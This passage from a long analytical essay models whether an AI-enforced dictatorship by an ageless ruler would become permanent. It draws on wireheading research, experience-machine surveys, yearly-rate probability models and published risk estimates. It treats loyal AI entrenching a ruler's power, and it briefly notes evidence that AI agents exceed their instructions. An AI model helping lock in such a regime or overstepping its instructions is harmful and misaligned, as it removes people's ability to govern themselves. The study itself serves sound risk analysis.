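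This is an informed guess, since nobody has made an em. If Hanson is right about brains in general, the ruler's mind would change more slowly with each century, and he would tend to keep the attitudes he had when it became inflexible. Nobody could replace him with a younger copy. He might become a poor ruler, confused by his own world and increasingly dependent on his AI officials, but still keep power. A change of heart would then be most likely in the first century or two.

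### Holding on to the founder

A ruler who did not want to become a different person could use technology to slow the change. The simplest method would be to have an AI record everything he said and did, and remind him of it. He would then always know what he had promised and to whom. But being reminded of what he once wanted would not make him want it again, just as adults who reread their teenage diaries do not usually regain the feelings they described.

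Records could even help the dictator's subjects. If he had once promised to hold elections within ten years, an accurate archive would still remind him of the promise in year 600. It would also preserve a record of the freer world he had forgotten, including his complaints about it. But he would control what the archive showed him, and he might stop consulting it.

Restoring the memories themselves would be harder. Engineers would have to know where the brain stores them, which biologists have not agreed on, and how to put them back without damaging newer ones. If it worked, the dictator might remember his wedding and his victory as if they had happened last week, but he would also recover his doubts unless he chose carefully which memories to restore.

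Running his mind as software would change the problem most. Error correction could keep a saved copy of the founder exact, like any other file. The regime could start that copy every morning, let it decide the day's business and delete it at night. His character would never drift or grow rigid, and he would never get bored. But he would wake each day expecting the world he had conquered, and after six hundred years he would need a briefing on everything that had happened since. The AI that prepared the briefing would largely determine what he decided.

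Restarting the founder every fifty years would give him more time to understand the world, but his subjects would have fewer real chances of release than there were restarts. If he had ruled for fifty years without relenting, an identical founder given much the same information would probably do the same, and so would the twentieth. An ageing human ruler would at least change somewhat from one century to the next.

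Copying the ruler's mind would create another danger for him. Parfit and Lewis debated the case of a person who divides into two people, each equally connected to the original. Running two copies of the ruler would produce such a case. Each would remember seizing power, think of the world as his own and know how the other planned to defend it. An AI loyal to "the ruler" would have to obey both, which it couldn't do once they disagreed. A careful ruler would make sure that only one copy ever ran, but he would have to trust whoever or whatever controlled the copies.

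### Would he get bored?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough with a fixed character would tire of life. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title and heroine from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos drank an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has happened, and she has become so cold and indifferent that she refuses a second dose and dies.

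Williams's argument depends on categorical desires, his term for desires that give a person a reason to go on living, such as the wish to finish a book or raise a child. Many other desires matter only if the person will still be alive, such as wanting a warm house for next winter. Williams thought that a person who kept the same character for ever would eventually run out of categorical desires. If the person's character changed, new ones could replace them, but it is unclear why the person should now look forward to that later life or count it as his own.

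John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that only some pleasures use themselves up. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may have no wish to climb it again. But people go back to good food, sex, music and prayer all their lives, and may never tire of them if they space them out. Fischer also doubts that a change of character spoils a long life. People already look forward to futures in which they will care about different things, as long as they change gradually and for reasons they can accept.

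Fischer seems right that boredom is not inevitable, and forgetting strengthens his case. Elina is bored partly because she remembers. A ruler who had lost all memory of his third century could hear his favourite opera as if for the first time. But memory loss would worsen the second half of Williams's dilemma, since the man enjoying the opera would be less connected to the founder.

A dictator can enjoy conquering the world only once, because afterwards nobody is left to conquer, but he may be able to enjoy giving orders and receiving praise again and again. If so, a dictator who mainly enjoyed the climb to power would be more likely to tire of holding it, and so to give it up, than one who liked being obeyed.

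If the dictator did get bored, he might hold an election for the novelty of it, but he would probably keep command of the AI and cancel the result once it stopped amusing him. He could also start wars between provinces or redesign his subjects. Since no one could restrain him, his boredom might make life under him worse.

He might abdicate instead. Diocletian gave up the Roman empire in 305 and is said to have boasted about his cabbages when colleagues asked him to return. Emperor Charles V, exhausted and crippled by gout, retired to a monastery in Spain in the 1550s. Both men were ill, which an ageless ruler would not be, and both left their thrones to other rulers. A bored dictator could likewise hand the work to his AI and retire. His subjects would be free only if he also told it to obey them, and by then he might not care enough about them to do so.

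Or he might die, as Elina did. If he needed regular treatment to stay young, missing it would be enough. His death would end the personal dictatorship, though any standing orders he left would remain in effect.

All of this assumes that he would put up with boredom. With superhuman doctors, he might prefer to treat it as a fault in his brain and have them repair it.

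## Judging what happens if the ruler turns to wireheading

A ruler who had his doctors repair his boredom would be taking a first step towards wireheading, which means altering one's own brain or mind to produce pleasure or satisfaction without the events that normally cause it. The word comes from experiments in which scientists put wires into animals' brains. Even if wireheading left the ruler so content that he had no reason to hurt anyone, the AI systems that police and govern his subjects would still be running.

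He could go about it in three ways:

- Direct stimulation: a device or drug acts on the brain circuits behind pleasure or desire.
- Self-editing: he changes his mind so that he feels content whatever happens.
- Simulated worlds: he lives among artificial experiences that feel real, perhaps as a conqueror, a lover or a composer.

These would leave him in very different states. Someone pressing a button for pleasure may do nothing else all day. Someone in a simulated world may be busy, but his orders might reach only simulated subjects. Someone who had edited himself could still govern. Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, has rare mutations that leave her almost free of pain, anxiety and fear, yet she had worked and raised a family before doctors noticed them in her sixties.

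### Wanting without liking

Direct stimulation has the most laboratory evidence, nearly all of it from rats. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, was giving a rat short electric pulses through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last pulse (National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds, 2024). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then reported that rats would press a lever with these pulses as the only reward.

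Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured how strong the attraction was. When the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and about five times an hour after that. When it sent a pulse to the right part of the brain, the rate could reach 7,000 an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Olds also put pedals at both ends of a box with an electrified grid between them, so that a rat had to cross the grid after every three pulses to get more. Well-fed rats endured stronger shocks to get the pulses than rats that had gone a day without food would endure to eat.

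The effect depended on where the electrode was. Rats with one in the hypothalamus, a region that helps to control hunger and sex, kept pressing the pedal until they were exhausted. A rat with the electrode further forward, in the septal area, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all day. A ruler whose device worked like the septal electrode might have enough after a few hours and go back to governing.

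A few people have behaved more like the rats that could not stop. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose thalamic electrode, implanted to relieve pain, also gave her erotic sensations. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes the details. At her worst she used it all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, but soon demanded the device back. In later years she had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on a young man, known as B-19, who pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a session and protested when staff disconnected him. These cases are rare. Many thousands of people now have brain electrodes,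 usually for Parkinson's disease, and few become compulsive, but their surgeons are not trying to produce pleasure.

The woman's anxiety suggests that people can crave something without much enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues call these two states "wanting" and "liking", and found in rats that they depend on different brain systems. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that evidence from people began to appear about ten years later. L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels in the brain, does not make ordinary people report more pleasure. When amphetamine or L-DOPA causes a dopamine surge, the size of the surge is a good guide to how much more of the drug people want, but a poor guide to how much they like it. Berridge and Terry Robinson, quoted in *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, describe the brain systems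 behind wanting as large and robust, and those behind liking as smaller and fragile.

A crude device could therefore leave a ruler desperate for something he barely enjoyed. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of the brain's pleasure networks, describes small "hotspots" in rodents where activity can raise or lower signs of liking, depending on the exact place. If superhuman doctors could use similar spots in people, they might be able to produce lasting bliss instead. Either bliss or craving could keep him at the device, but a craving ruler would be easier to manipulate, because whoever controlled the device could get him to sign almost anything.

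### Would he plug in?

A ruler, unlike a rat, could find out what wireheading does before trying it. The nearest evidence on what he would decide comes from a thought experiment. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose your experiences for two years at a time. In his 1989 version, you would enter for life and forget having done so. Nozick thought we would refuse because we want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of it. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide". The New Statesman (2025) recalls this phrase and adds that virtual reality has made the choice less fanciful.

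Researchers have since tested his guess by varying the story. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports surveys by Dan Weijers and by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave (*If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*). Weijers (2018) questioned American adults online (*Experience Machine Experiments*).

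| Survey | Choice | Share preferring the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Enter Nozick's 1974 machine | 16% |
| Weijers (2014) | Choose for a stranger who has already spent half her life in one | 55% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | Enter a machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | Take a pill that gives pleasure without changing what you perceive | 53% |
| de Brigard | Stay in the machine, when real life is a maximum-security prison | 87% |
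| de Brigard | Stay in the machine, when real life is that of a millionaire artist in Monaco | About 50% |
| Weijers (2018) | Accept a permanent place | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, when family and friends have all entered machines of their own | 68% |

The samples are small, with 24 students per version, so the 13% who chose the real prison were about three people. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, explains the results better than a love of reality does. Rowland objects that de Brigard's stories are biased the other way, since the machine is the status quo for anyone who imagines already living in it. The bias is a problem for philosophers who want to know whether reality matters in itself, but it is useful for predicting a ruler's behaviour, because it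 suggests that he would be slow to enter a machine and slow to leave it.

The pill is probably the best guide to self-editing, because self-editing would change how the ruler felt without taking away his palace or his power. If so, he would be more likely to edit himself than to enter a simulation. The rise from 42% to 68% also matters, because a ruler who had outlived or driven away everyone he loved would have little company to lose. In the same 2018 survey, people who had recently felt depressed were more willing to accept a place, though Weijers had not yet corrected for the large number of factors he tested.

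Other features of the ruler's position would put him off wireheading. In the 2014 study, about a third of those who refused to enter the machine had ignored the rules of the story, for instance by worrying that it might break down. A ruler would be right to worry about that, and about enemies who might unplug him. He would also be giving up the government of the world, which is more to lose than an ordinary job. The philosopher Basil Smith objects that people filling in a questionnaire do not face a real decision. The encyclopedia replies that their detachment may make their judgements more rational. That is a reasonable defence when the surveys are used to judge what has value, but it doesn't help us predict what a particular man would do.

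I would not use these surveys to estimate how likely he is to choose wireheading. But he would face the choice for a very long time. Even if he had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting in any given year, he would probably start within his first thousand years.

### Power, or the feeling of power

Whether a simulated empire could satisfy a tyrant depends on what he wants from a real one. Some of Habryka's critics think that people can enjoy frightening others for its own sake, but a commenter on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* suggests that they enjoy only the feeling it gives them. If a sadist began to feel awful whenever he dominated someone, he would probably stop, so power was only a means to that feeling. On that view, a stronger version of the feeling, with no victims, should satisfy him at least as well.

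The reply in the thread is that this way of thinking leads to wireheading, which some people might choose but probably not most. By the same reasoning, one could redescribe every desire as a desire for the enjoyment of satisfying it. Another comment's test is whether you would still want the thing if it stopped making you feel good. People stop watching a film they don't enjoy, but parents keep looking after their children even when it is miserable. The commenter thinks dominating others is more like watching films, but would rather not risk the fate of the world on being right.

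The test proves less than it seems to, because a desire can depend on enjoyment without being a desire only for enjoyment. Someone might drop a friend whose company had become miserable, yet refuse to exchange a friend he liked for a convincing actor. Similarly, a tyrant who would give up cruelty if it made him feel sick might still insist that his victims be real.

This dispute matters less to his subjects than one might expect, because even if the ruler wants only the feeling, he can keep his real empire. The AI runs it without any effort from him while he enjoys a better imaginary one. He also has a reason to keep it, since a man lying helpless in a machine needs electricity, doctors and guards, and controlling everyone who might take them away is one way to secure them.

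### Who governs after he withdraws

The regime's future depends on what he does with his authority before he stops paying attention.

**He hands over power first.** Suppose he orders the AI, including its weapons, to obey an elected government, and then enters his machine. The dictatorship ends that day. This is a release, and wireheading may have made it easier by giving him something he prefers to ruling. He might fear that the new government would switch him off or put him on trial, but he could keep a few AI guards with orders only to defend his building. That would be worth accepting for everyone else's freedom, provided the guards could not expand their duties. If he kept the right to return and take command, his subjects would be free only until he used it. If he gave his power to a favourite son, they would have a new dictator.

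**He leaves standing orders.** He tells the AI to keep the peace, protect him and carry on as before. This is probably the most tempting choice, because he gives up nothing. He is still formally the ruler and could free everyone with a single order. But he is the only person left who can change the orders, and he has stopped caring what they are, so this amounts to freezing, even if he never meant to bind himself.

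His subjects could be worse off than if he had died. He may have arranged for elections after his death, but the AI would not call them while doctors kept him alive in the machine. Human governments decay when a ruler neglects them. The Wanli emperor of China withdrew from much of his work in the late 1580s, and for some thirty years he refused to see most of his ministers or to fill many vacant posts. The state weakened, and his dynasty lost Beijing in 1644, 24 years after his death. An AI administration does not need a ruler to meet ministers or fill posts, so it might survive a far longer absence.

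**He leaves no clear orders.** Perhaps the habit crept up on him. The AI then has to decide what his silence means, and its designers may never have considered the question:

| How the AI interprets his silence | Effect on the regime |
|---|---|
| It keeps applying his last policies | Freezing by default |
| It asks him about each decision | Freezing in practice, if he says whatever gets him back to the machine soonest |
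| It puts his comfort and safety first | Freezing, perhaps with harsher controls, because free people might threaten him |
| It predicts what he would have wanted before he withdrew | Exit or freezing, depending on the prediction |
| It treats his office as vacant and follows a law of succession | Exit, if the law gives power to the public |
| It stops working | Exit, possibly through chaos and hunger |

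A cautious designer would probably choose one of the interpretations that keep the regime going. If the AI took the ruler's silence as permission to free his subjects, he could lose control of the world just because he was ill for a month.

A simulated world adds another difficulty, because a ruler who has forgotten that he entered it, as in Nozick's later version, may believe that he is still governing. He might come to pity his simulated subjects and order free elections for them. His change of heart could be sincere, but an AI that took the order literally would hold the elections only in the simulation, and his real subjects would remain under the dictatorship.

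Self-editing is harder to classify, because the ruler continues to govern. He can still free his subjects, but he may have removed the boredom, loneliness or guilt that might have led him to do it. If he also removed his fear and pride, he could become less determined to keep control. The result would depend on what he removed, but a ruler who has made himself content with whatever he has would tend to leave things as they are. That would lower the chance of release even though he had not forbidden it.

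### Harmless rulers and closed futures

A dictatorship can remain irreversible even after its ruler becomes harmless, which people often overlook. Suppose a man who used to torture prisoners now spends his days conducting imaginary orchestras. The prisons are empty, and life for everyone else may be far better. But if the AI still breaks up every movement that might replace him, people have no more say over who governs them than before. Their prospects may even be worse, because a cruel ruler who still took an interest in them might have become kinder.

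A ruler who wants nothing from other people can also greatly reduce the value of the future. One commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* imagines a selfish dictator who stores away most of the resources within reach to prolong his own life, and keeps only a small bubble of activity around him. An AI ordered to keep a wireheaded ruler happy for as long as possible might do the same, saving the fuel of whole star systems for him alone. Under the value test, that could be an enormous loss, even though he had not been cruel to anyone since he withdrew.

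### Safeguards before a permanent change

A cautious AI that explains a permanent order and asks again before obeying it would have special reason to do so if the ruler chose wireheading, because a man in constant bliss would be unlikely to complain if something had gone wrong.

The obvious first step would be a short trial, after which he returns to his ordinary state. If the AI could run his mind as software, it could test the change on a copy, though the copy might object to being used this way. The AI could also choose a kind of stimulation that wears off, like that of the septal rats. It could require him to name someone to govern in his absence, which would at least prevent him from withdrawing without leaving any orders.

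If he still wanted to go ahead, the AI could restore his ordinary mind at fixed intervals and ask whether to continue. His subjects would then keep some chance of release, though perhaps a small one. If the AI woke him every fifty years and he had a 1% chance of freeing them each time, they would have about an 18% chance of release over a thousand years. They would do far better if his standing orders lapsed and power passed to an elected government unless he renewed the orders each time he woke. His indifference would then help them, since keeping them under his rule would take effort, but he might never agree to the arrangement for that reason.

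The woman in the 1986 case shows why even waking the ruler could go badly. She wanted other people to keep the device from her, and then she wanted it back. Relatives and doctors can refuse such a demand because they do not have to obey the patient, but a loyal AI that followed the ruler's latest order would hand the device back every time he asked.

The ruler could also order the AI to skip any safeguards, wirehead him immediately and never wake him. This would be a clear instruction from the only person the AI serves. If it obeys, the safeguards protect him only until he loses patience with them. An AI that refused would be putting its own view of his interests above his commands, and a ruler who expected that might not have trusted it with his army. He could make the safeguards impossible to cancel while he was still calm enough to want them, but he would have to see the danger in time.

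Even then, most of these safeguards would be for the ruler's benefit. The AI might spend a hundred years checking that he truly wanted endless bliss without ever asking the people he ruled whether they wanted to keep living under his orders.

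## Combining the answers into an estimate of permanence

George Orwell's *1984* lists four ways a ruling group can lose power: a foreign enemy conquers it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented middle group form, or it loses the confidence and the will to govern. Caplan quotes the passage in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Loyal AI would prevent most of the first three. A single ageless ruler would lose power the fourth way only if he decided to free his subjects before making that impossible.

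A simple model can show how these possibilities fit together. Nobody has observed such a ruler, so all the model's yearly rates are invented and its results are illustrations, not forecasts.

### A race between release and freezing

As before, let *r* and *f* be the constant yearly chances of release and freezing while the ruler's mind stays open. The chance that freezing comes first, making the regime permanent, is

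*f* / (*f* + *r*)

Suppose *f* is 0.2% a year and *r* is 0.6%. Then the chance of permanence is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 25%, and the open period lasts 125 years on average.

Only the ratio of the two rates affects the chance of permanence. If both were a hundred times smaller, the open period would average 12,500 years, but the chance would still be 25%. A low chance of freezing in any given year therefore doesn't make permanence unlikely if the ruler is also very unlikely to free anyone. *AGI and Lock-in* argues more generally that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering some stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually.

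Suppose the ruler also has a 0.2% chance each year of withdrawing into wireheading, and that in 70% of cases he leaves standing orders that keep the regime going. In the other 30%, the regime ends, for example because he hands over power first. The yearly chance of permanence rises to 0.2% + 0.7 × 0.2%, or 0.34%, and the yearly chance of an ending rises to 0.66%. The overall chance of permanence is then 34%, and the open period averages 100 years.

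| Years since the takeover | Ruler's mind still open | Regime frozen | Regime ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 21% | 42% |
| 300 | 5% | 32% | 63% |
| 500 | Under 1% | 34% | 66% |

A subject might be unable to tell an open regime from a frozen one, since both would have the same ruler and police. But a little over a third of the regimes that survive for a century are already frozen by then, as are nearly nine in ten of those that survive for three centuries. Someone born in year 300 would therefore have much less reason for hope than someone born in year one.

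### What a small yearly risk adds up to

"Permanent" has so far meant only that the ruler can no longer choose to free his subjects. A frozen regime could still end, for example if its AI failed or a rival appeared. For the regime to have an even chance of lasting *T* years, its yearly risk of ending must be no more than about 0.69/*T*. That is about 0.07% for a thousand years and about 0.00007% for a million.

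These standards are hard to meet. If the risk of a forced ending is 0.1% a year, as in the example of the politically secure dictator, a regime that was frozen from the start has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. Adding the same risk to the model with wireheading lowers the chance that the regime is still in place after a thousand years from 34% to about 12.5%.

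*AGI and Lock-in* is more confident that a regime could meet such standards, but it assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a lasting institution and give it the means to defend itself. It is especially confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because this would not require any growth or new technology. It gives at least a 20% chance that stability for trillions of years is feasible. To last that long, a regime would have to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens or unforeseeable physical events. These judgements are about what a determined regime could do and don't cover how likely anyone is to try.

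### Not knowing the yearly risk

The calculations above treat the yearly risk as known, but in practice we would be guessing, and this uncertainty can greatly raise the chance that the regime lasts a very long time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.2% a year and a 50% chance that it is zero. The average risk is 0.1%, and the regime has at least a 50% chance of lasting a million years. With a known risk of 0.1% a year, it would have almost no chance of lasting that long.

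A gamma distribution is a less crude way to describe this uncertainty. It spreads our belief over all positive rates, and a number called its shape determines how widely. A low shape puts a lot of belief on rates close to zero, balanced by some belief in rates far above the average. With mean *m* and shape *k*, the chance of lasting *T* years is

(1 + *mT*/*k*)^(−*k*)

The average risk is 0.1% a year in every row of this table:

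| What we know about the risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1% | 37% | Practically zero |
| Shape 2 | 44% | About 1 in 250,000 |
| Shape 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Shape 0.5 | 58% | About 2% |
| Shape 0.1 | 79% | 40% |

With a shape of 0.5, there is about a 2.5% chance that the true risk is below one in a million a year. Most of the 2% chance of lasting a million years comes from these very stable regimes. Uncertainty about the risk therefore makes a very long dictatorship more likely than the average risk suggests. But the estimated chance of lasting a million years ranges from almost zero to 40% depending on the shape, and nobody knows how to choose it. The estimates for a thousand years are less sensitive to the shape.

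If the regime survives for a long time, an observer should lower his estimate of its risk of ending. With a shape of 0.5, the estimated risk falls from one in 1,000 a year at the start to one in 3,000 after a thousand years. The regime has an even chance of lasting at least 1,500 years from the start, and if it survives a thousand years, it has an even chance of lasting another 4,500. This pattern is called a Lomax distribution. *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine* (2018) uses it to model recovery times, where the longer one has waited, the longer one should expect to keep waiting.

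*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) describes a similar rule for things that do not wear out, such as technologies: the older they are, the longer they can be expected to last. An ageless ruler might follow it too. The estimated chance of his rule ending can fall even if his mind has not changed, because the observer has learned that he is probably one of the stubborn rulers. By contrast, in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", the regime itself becomes safer as it invests in its own security.

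### Three rulers

The verdict on any particular dictatorship would depend on what kind of man ran it. Suppose that each of three rulers faces a one in 20,000 chance a year of a forced ending, whether or not he has frozen, and that otherwise they differ as follows:

| | Open-minded ruler | Fanatic who freezes early | Ruler who withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of release | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
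| Yearly chance of freezing | 0.05% | 20% | None |
| Yearly chance of wireheading | None | None | 1%, with standing orders in 70% of cases |
| Chance that the regime freezes | 5% | 99% | 58% |
| Chance that it ends within 100 years | 62% | 1% | About 30% |
| Chance that it ends within 1,000 years | 95% | 5% | 45% |

If a regime counts as irreversible under the probability test when its chance of ending within a thousand years is below 10%, the four tests give these verdicts:

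| Test | Open-minded ruler | Fanatic who freezes early | Ruler who withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects' test | Irreversible until he relents | Irreversible | Irreversible until he hands over power |
| No-exit test | Reversible | Irreversible once he has frozen | Reversible, if he can still give an order |
| Probability test | Reversible | Irreversible | Reversible at the takeover, but irreversible once he has left standing orders |
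| Value test | Probably reversible, unless he does lasting damage first | Depends on his aims and how long the regime lasts | Depends on how much the AI uses up on his behalf |

For the open-minded ruler, the estimate depends on how his yearly chance of releasing his subjects compares with his yearly chance of freezing. If his chance of freezing were ten times higher, at 0.5% a year, the chance that the regime froze would rise from 5% to 33%. His subjects would then have good reason to worry, even though he would still be twice as likely in any given year to free them as to freeze.

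The fanatic's chance of release has little effect on the estimate, because he freezes after about five years on average. Even if he were ten times as likely to relent, he would still freeze first in about 95% of cases. The risk of a forced ending after he freezes matters more. Raising it from one in 20,000 a year to one in 1,000 would raise the chance that his regime ends within a thousand years from 5% to 63%. The answer also depends on the period considered, since even at one in 20,000 a year his regime would almost certainly end within a million years.

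For the ruler who withdraws, the outcome depends mostly on what happens to his authority. The chance of freezing would fall from 58% to 17% if he left standing orders in only 20% of cases, and rise to 79% if he left them in 95%. The designers of his AI might therefore affect his subjects' prospects more than his own character did, by deciding what the AI would do if he stopped giving orders.

### Published estimates

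The best-known published figures are for stable totalitarianism, which overlaps with AI-stabilised personal dictatorship but isn't the same thing. 80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses to estimate the risk over roughly the next century:

| Step | Chance | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, particularly AI, makes it possible for a regime to entrench itself | 25% | Powerful AI could help a regime deal with rivals, resistance and succession |
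| A leader or group tries to do it | 25% | Autocracies will probably persist, and some past rulers tried to stay in power indefinitely |
| They gain a decisive advantage and succeed | 5% | They would face technical problems, resistance and changes they could not foresee |

The product of the three numbers is about 0.3%, which 80,000 Hours summarises as below 1%. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about all three and encourages readers to try their own.

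The first two probabilities could arguably be higher. MacAskill's essay for Forethought cites a forecast on the prediction website Metaculus that gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2100. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it feasible for a regime to entrench itself, though AGI alone would not guarantee that it could. MacAskill also thinks it fairly likely that some people would try, because rulers have so often tried to make their beliefs prevail permanently. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Someone who put the first two steps at 90% and 75%, and kept the third at 5%, would get a total of about 3.4%.

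Caplan's estimate covers a much longer period. He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also explained how some developments would change his mind:

| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and people remain free to make their own reproductive choices | 3% |
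| The same screening exists, but governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two figures differ by a factor of 250, so Caplan's estimate depends mostly on whether the world unites under one government. If those were the only two outcomes, his overall 5% would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state. He expected any such state to begin democratically and thought it might then decay. Bostrom suggested in 2006 that one nation might instead use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the others. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough.

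Someone who thinks that AI could give one country or company a lasting lead should therefore probably give an estimate above 5%. Caplan also doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because the real threat to them came from secret sceptics within the party. A ruler who had replaced his party with loyal AI would not face that threat.

The two estimates are closer than they look. If Caplan's 5% were spread evenly over the thousand years, it would be about 0.5% per century, compared with 80,000 Hours' 0.3%. But the agreement isn't strong evidence, because Caplan's estimate requires a world government that lasts at least a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours includes regimes that control only part of the world. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, and that readers who feared for their own future were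 taking his chapter too seriously.

A more recent profile, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, considers how AI could leave a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. It calls the chance of this high enough to be very concerning but far from guaranteed, and ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. 80,000 Hours listed stable totalitarianism only as an "emerging challenge" when it shared its article on the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum. The higher ranking may partly reflect the newer profile's broader subject, because power can become dangerously concentrated without the regime being totalitarian or permanent.

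### Arising and lasting

The chance of a permanent dictatorship is the chance that a dictatorship arises, multiplied by the chance that it becomes permanent if it does. The release-and-freezing model covers only the second factor. If the chance that one person takes over the world this century were an illustrative 2%, and the chance of permanence after that were 34%, the chance of both would be about 0.7%.

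*Extreme power concentration* discusses how power might become concentrated separately from why that would be hard to undo. Power might become concentrated through AI-assisted coups, through enormous wealth, or because people could no longer understand what was happening and organise against it. One reason it would then be hard to undo is that strikes achieve nothing when machines do all the work. The 80,000 Hours calculation is harder to separate, because its 5% step includes both gaining a decisive advantage and becoming entrenched. That 5% could mean a 10% chance of gaining the advantage and a 50% chance of lasting, or the reverse. The overall risk would be the same, but people already living under the regime would have much worse prospects in the first case, because the regime would be five times as likely to last.

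Arguments about whether a dictatorship would arise are easily confused with arguments about whether it would last. Hanson's doubt that a single AI could suddenly overtake everyone else, for example, concerns only whether a dictatorship would arise. The evidence that current AI agents exceed their instructions is relevant to both questions, because such behaviour would make a coup riskier to attempt and an AI-run state less reliable afterwards.

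The two parts are not independent either. If malevolent people are more likely to seize power, as Althaus and Baumann argue, and less willing to give it up, the chance of permanence should be estimated for the sort of person who would take over the world, rather than for someone picked at random.

### Weak points of the model

If the rates are constant, a ruler who never freezes is certain to free his subjects eventually. But if his habits harden as he ages, release could become less likely every century. If his yearly chance of freeing them started at 0.6% and halved every hundred years, he would have about a 42% chance of never doing so, even if he never froze. In that case, there would be no particular moment when the regime became permanent.

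Freezing could be gradual too. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a regime need not make all the sacrifices that stability requires at once, have all the technology from the start, or decide immediately what it wants to preserve. The ruler might begin by telling his AI to wait a month before carrying out any order to give up power. Later he might extend the wait to a year, and later still require the agreement of a saved copy of his younger self. Each step would seem modest, and he might never notice that he had frozen.

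The same trait could make a ruler both less likely to release his subjects and more likely to freeze. Suppose half of all possible rulers have a 1.1% chance of release and a 0.05% chance of freezing each year, while the other half have a 0.1% chance of release and a 0.35% chance of freezing. The averages are still 0.6% and 0.2%, but the chance of permanence rises from 25% to 41% because most rulers in the second group eventually freeze.

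A freed world might fall under another dictator. Suppose each new dictatorship has a 34% chance of becoming permanent, and each time one ends, freedom has a 50% chance of lasting for good. The world then has about a 51% chance of ending up under a permanent dictatorship, though not necessarily the first ruler's. If freedom instead has a 90% chance of lasting, that figure falls to about 36%. A free society might therefore need some permanent safeguards, such as a ban on giving one person control of every weapon.

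The most serious weakness is that the inputs are invented, and no calculation can make up for not knowing the rates. If *f* stays at 0.2% a year, a release rate of 6% makes the chance of permanence about 3%, while a release rate of 0.06% makes it 77%. The optimists' estimate of a 90 to 99% chance of a good outcome can't be used to choose between these rates, because it doesn't measure release. Nor can studies of personality, forgetting and the effects of power, because they followed people for a few decades at most and none of those people was a world dictator.
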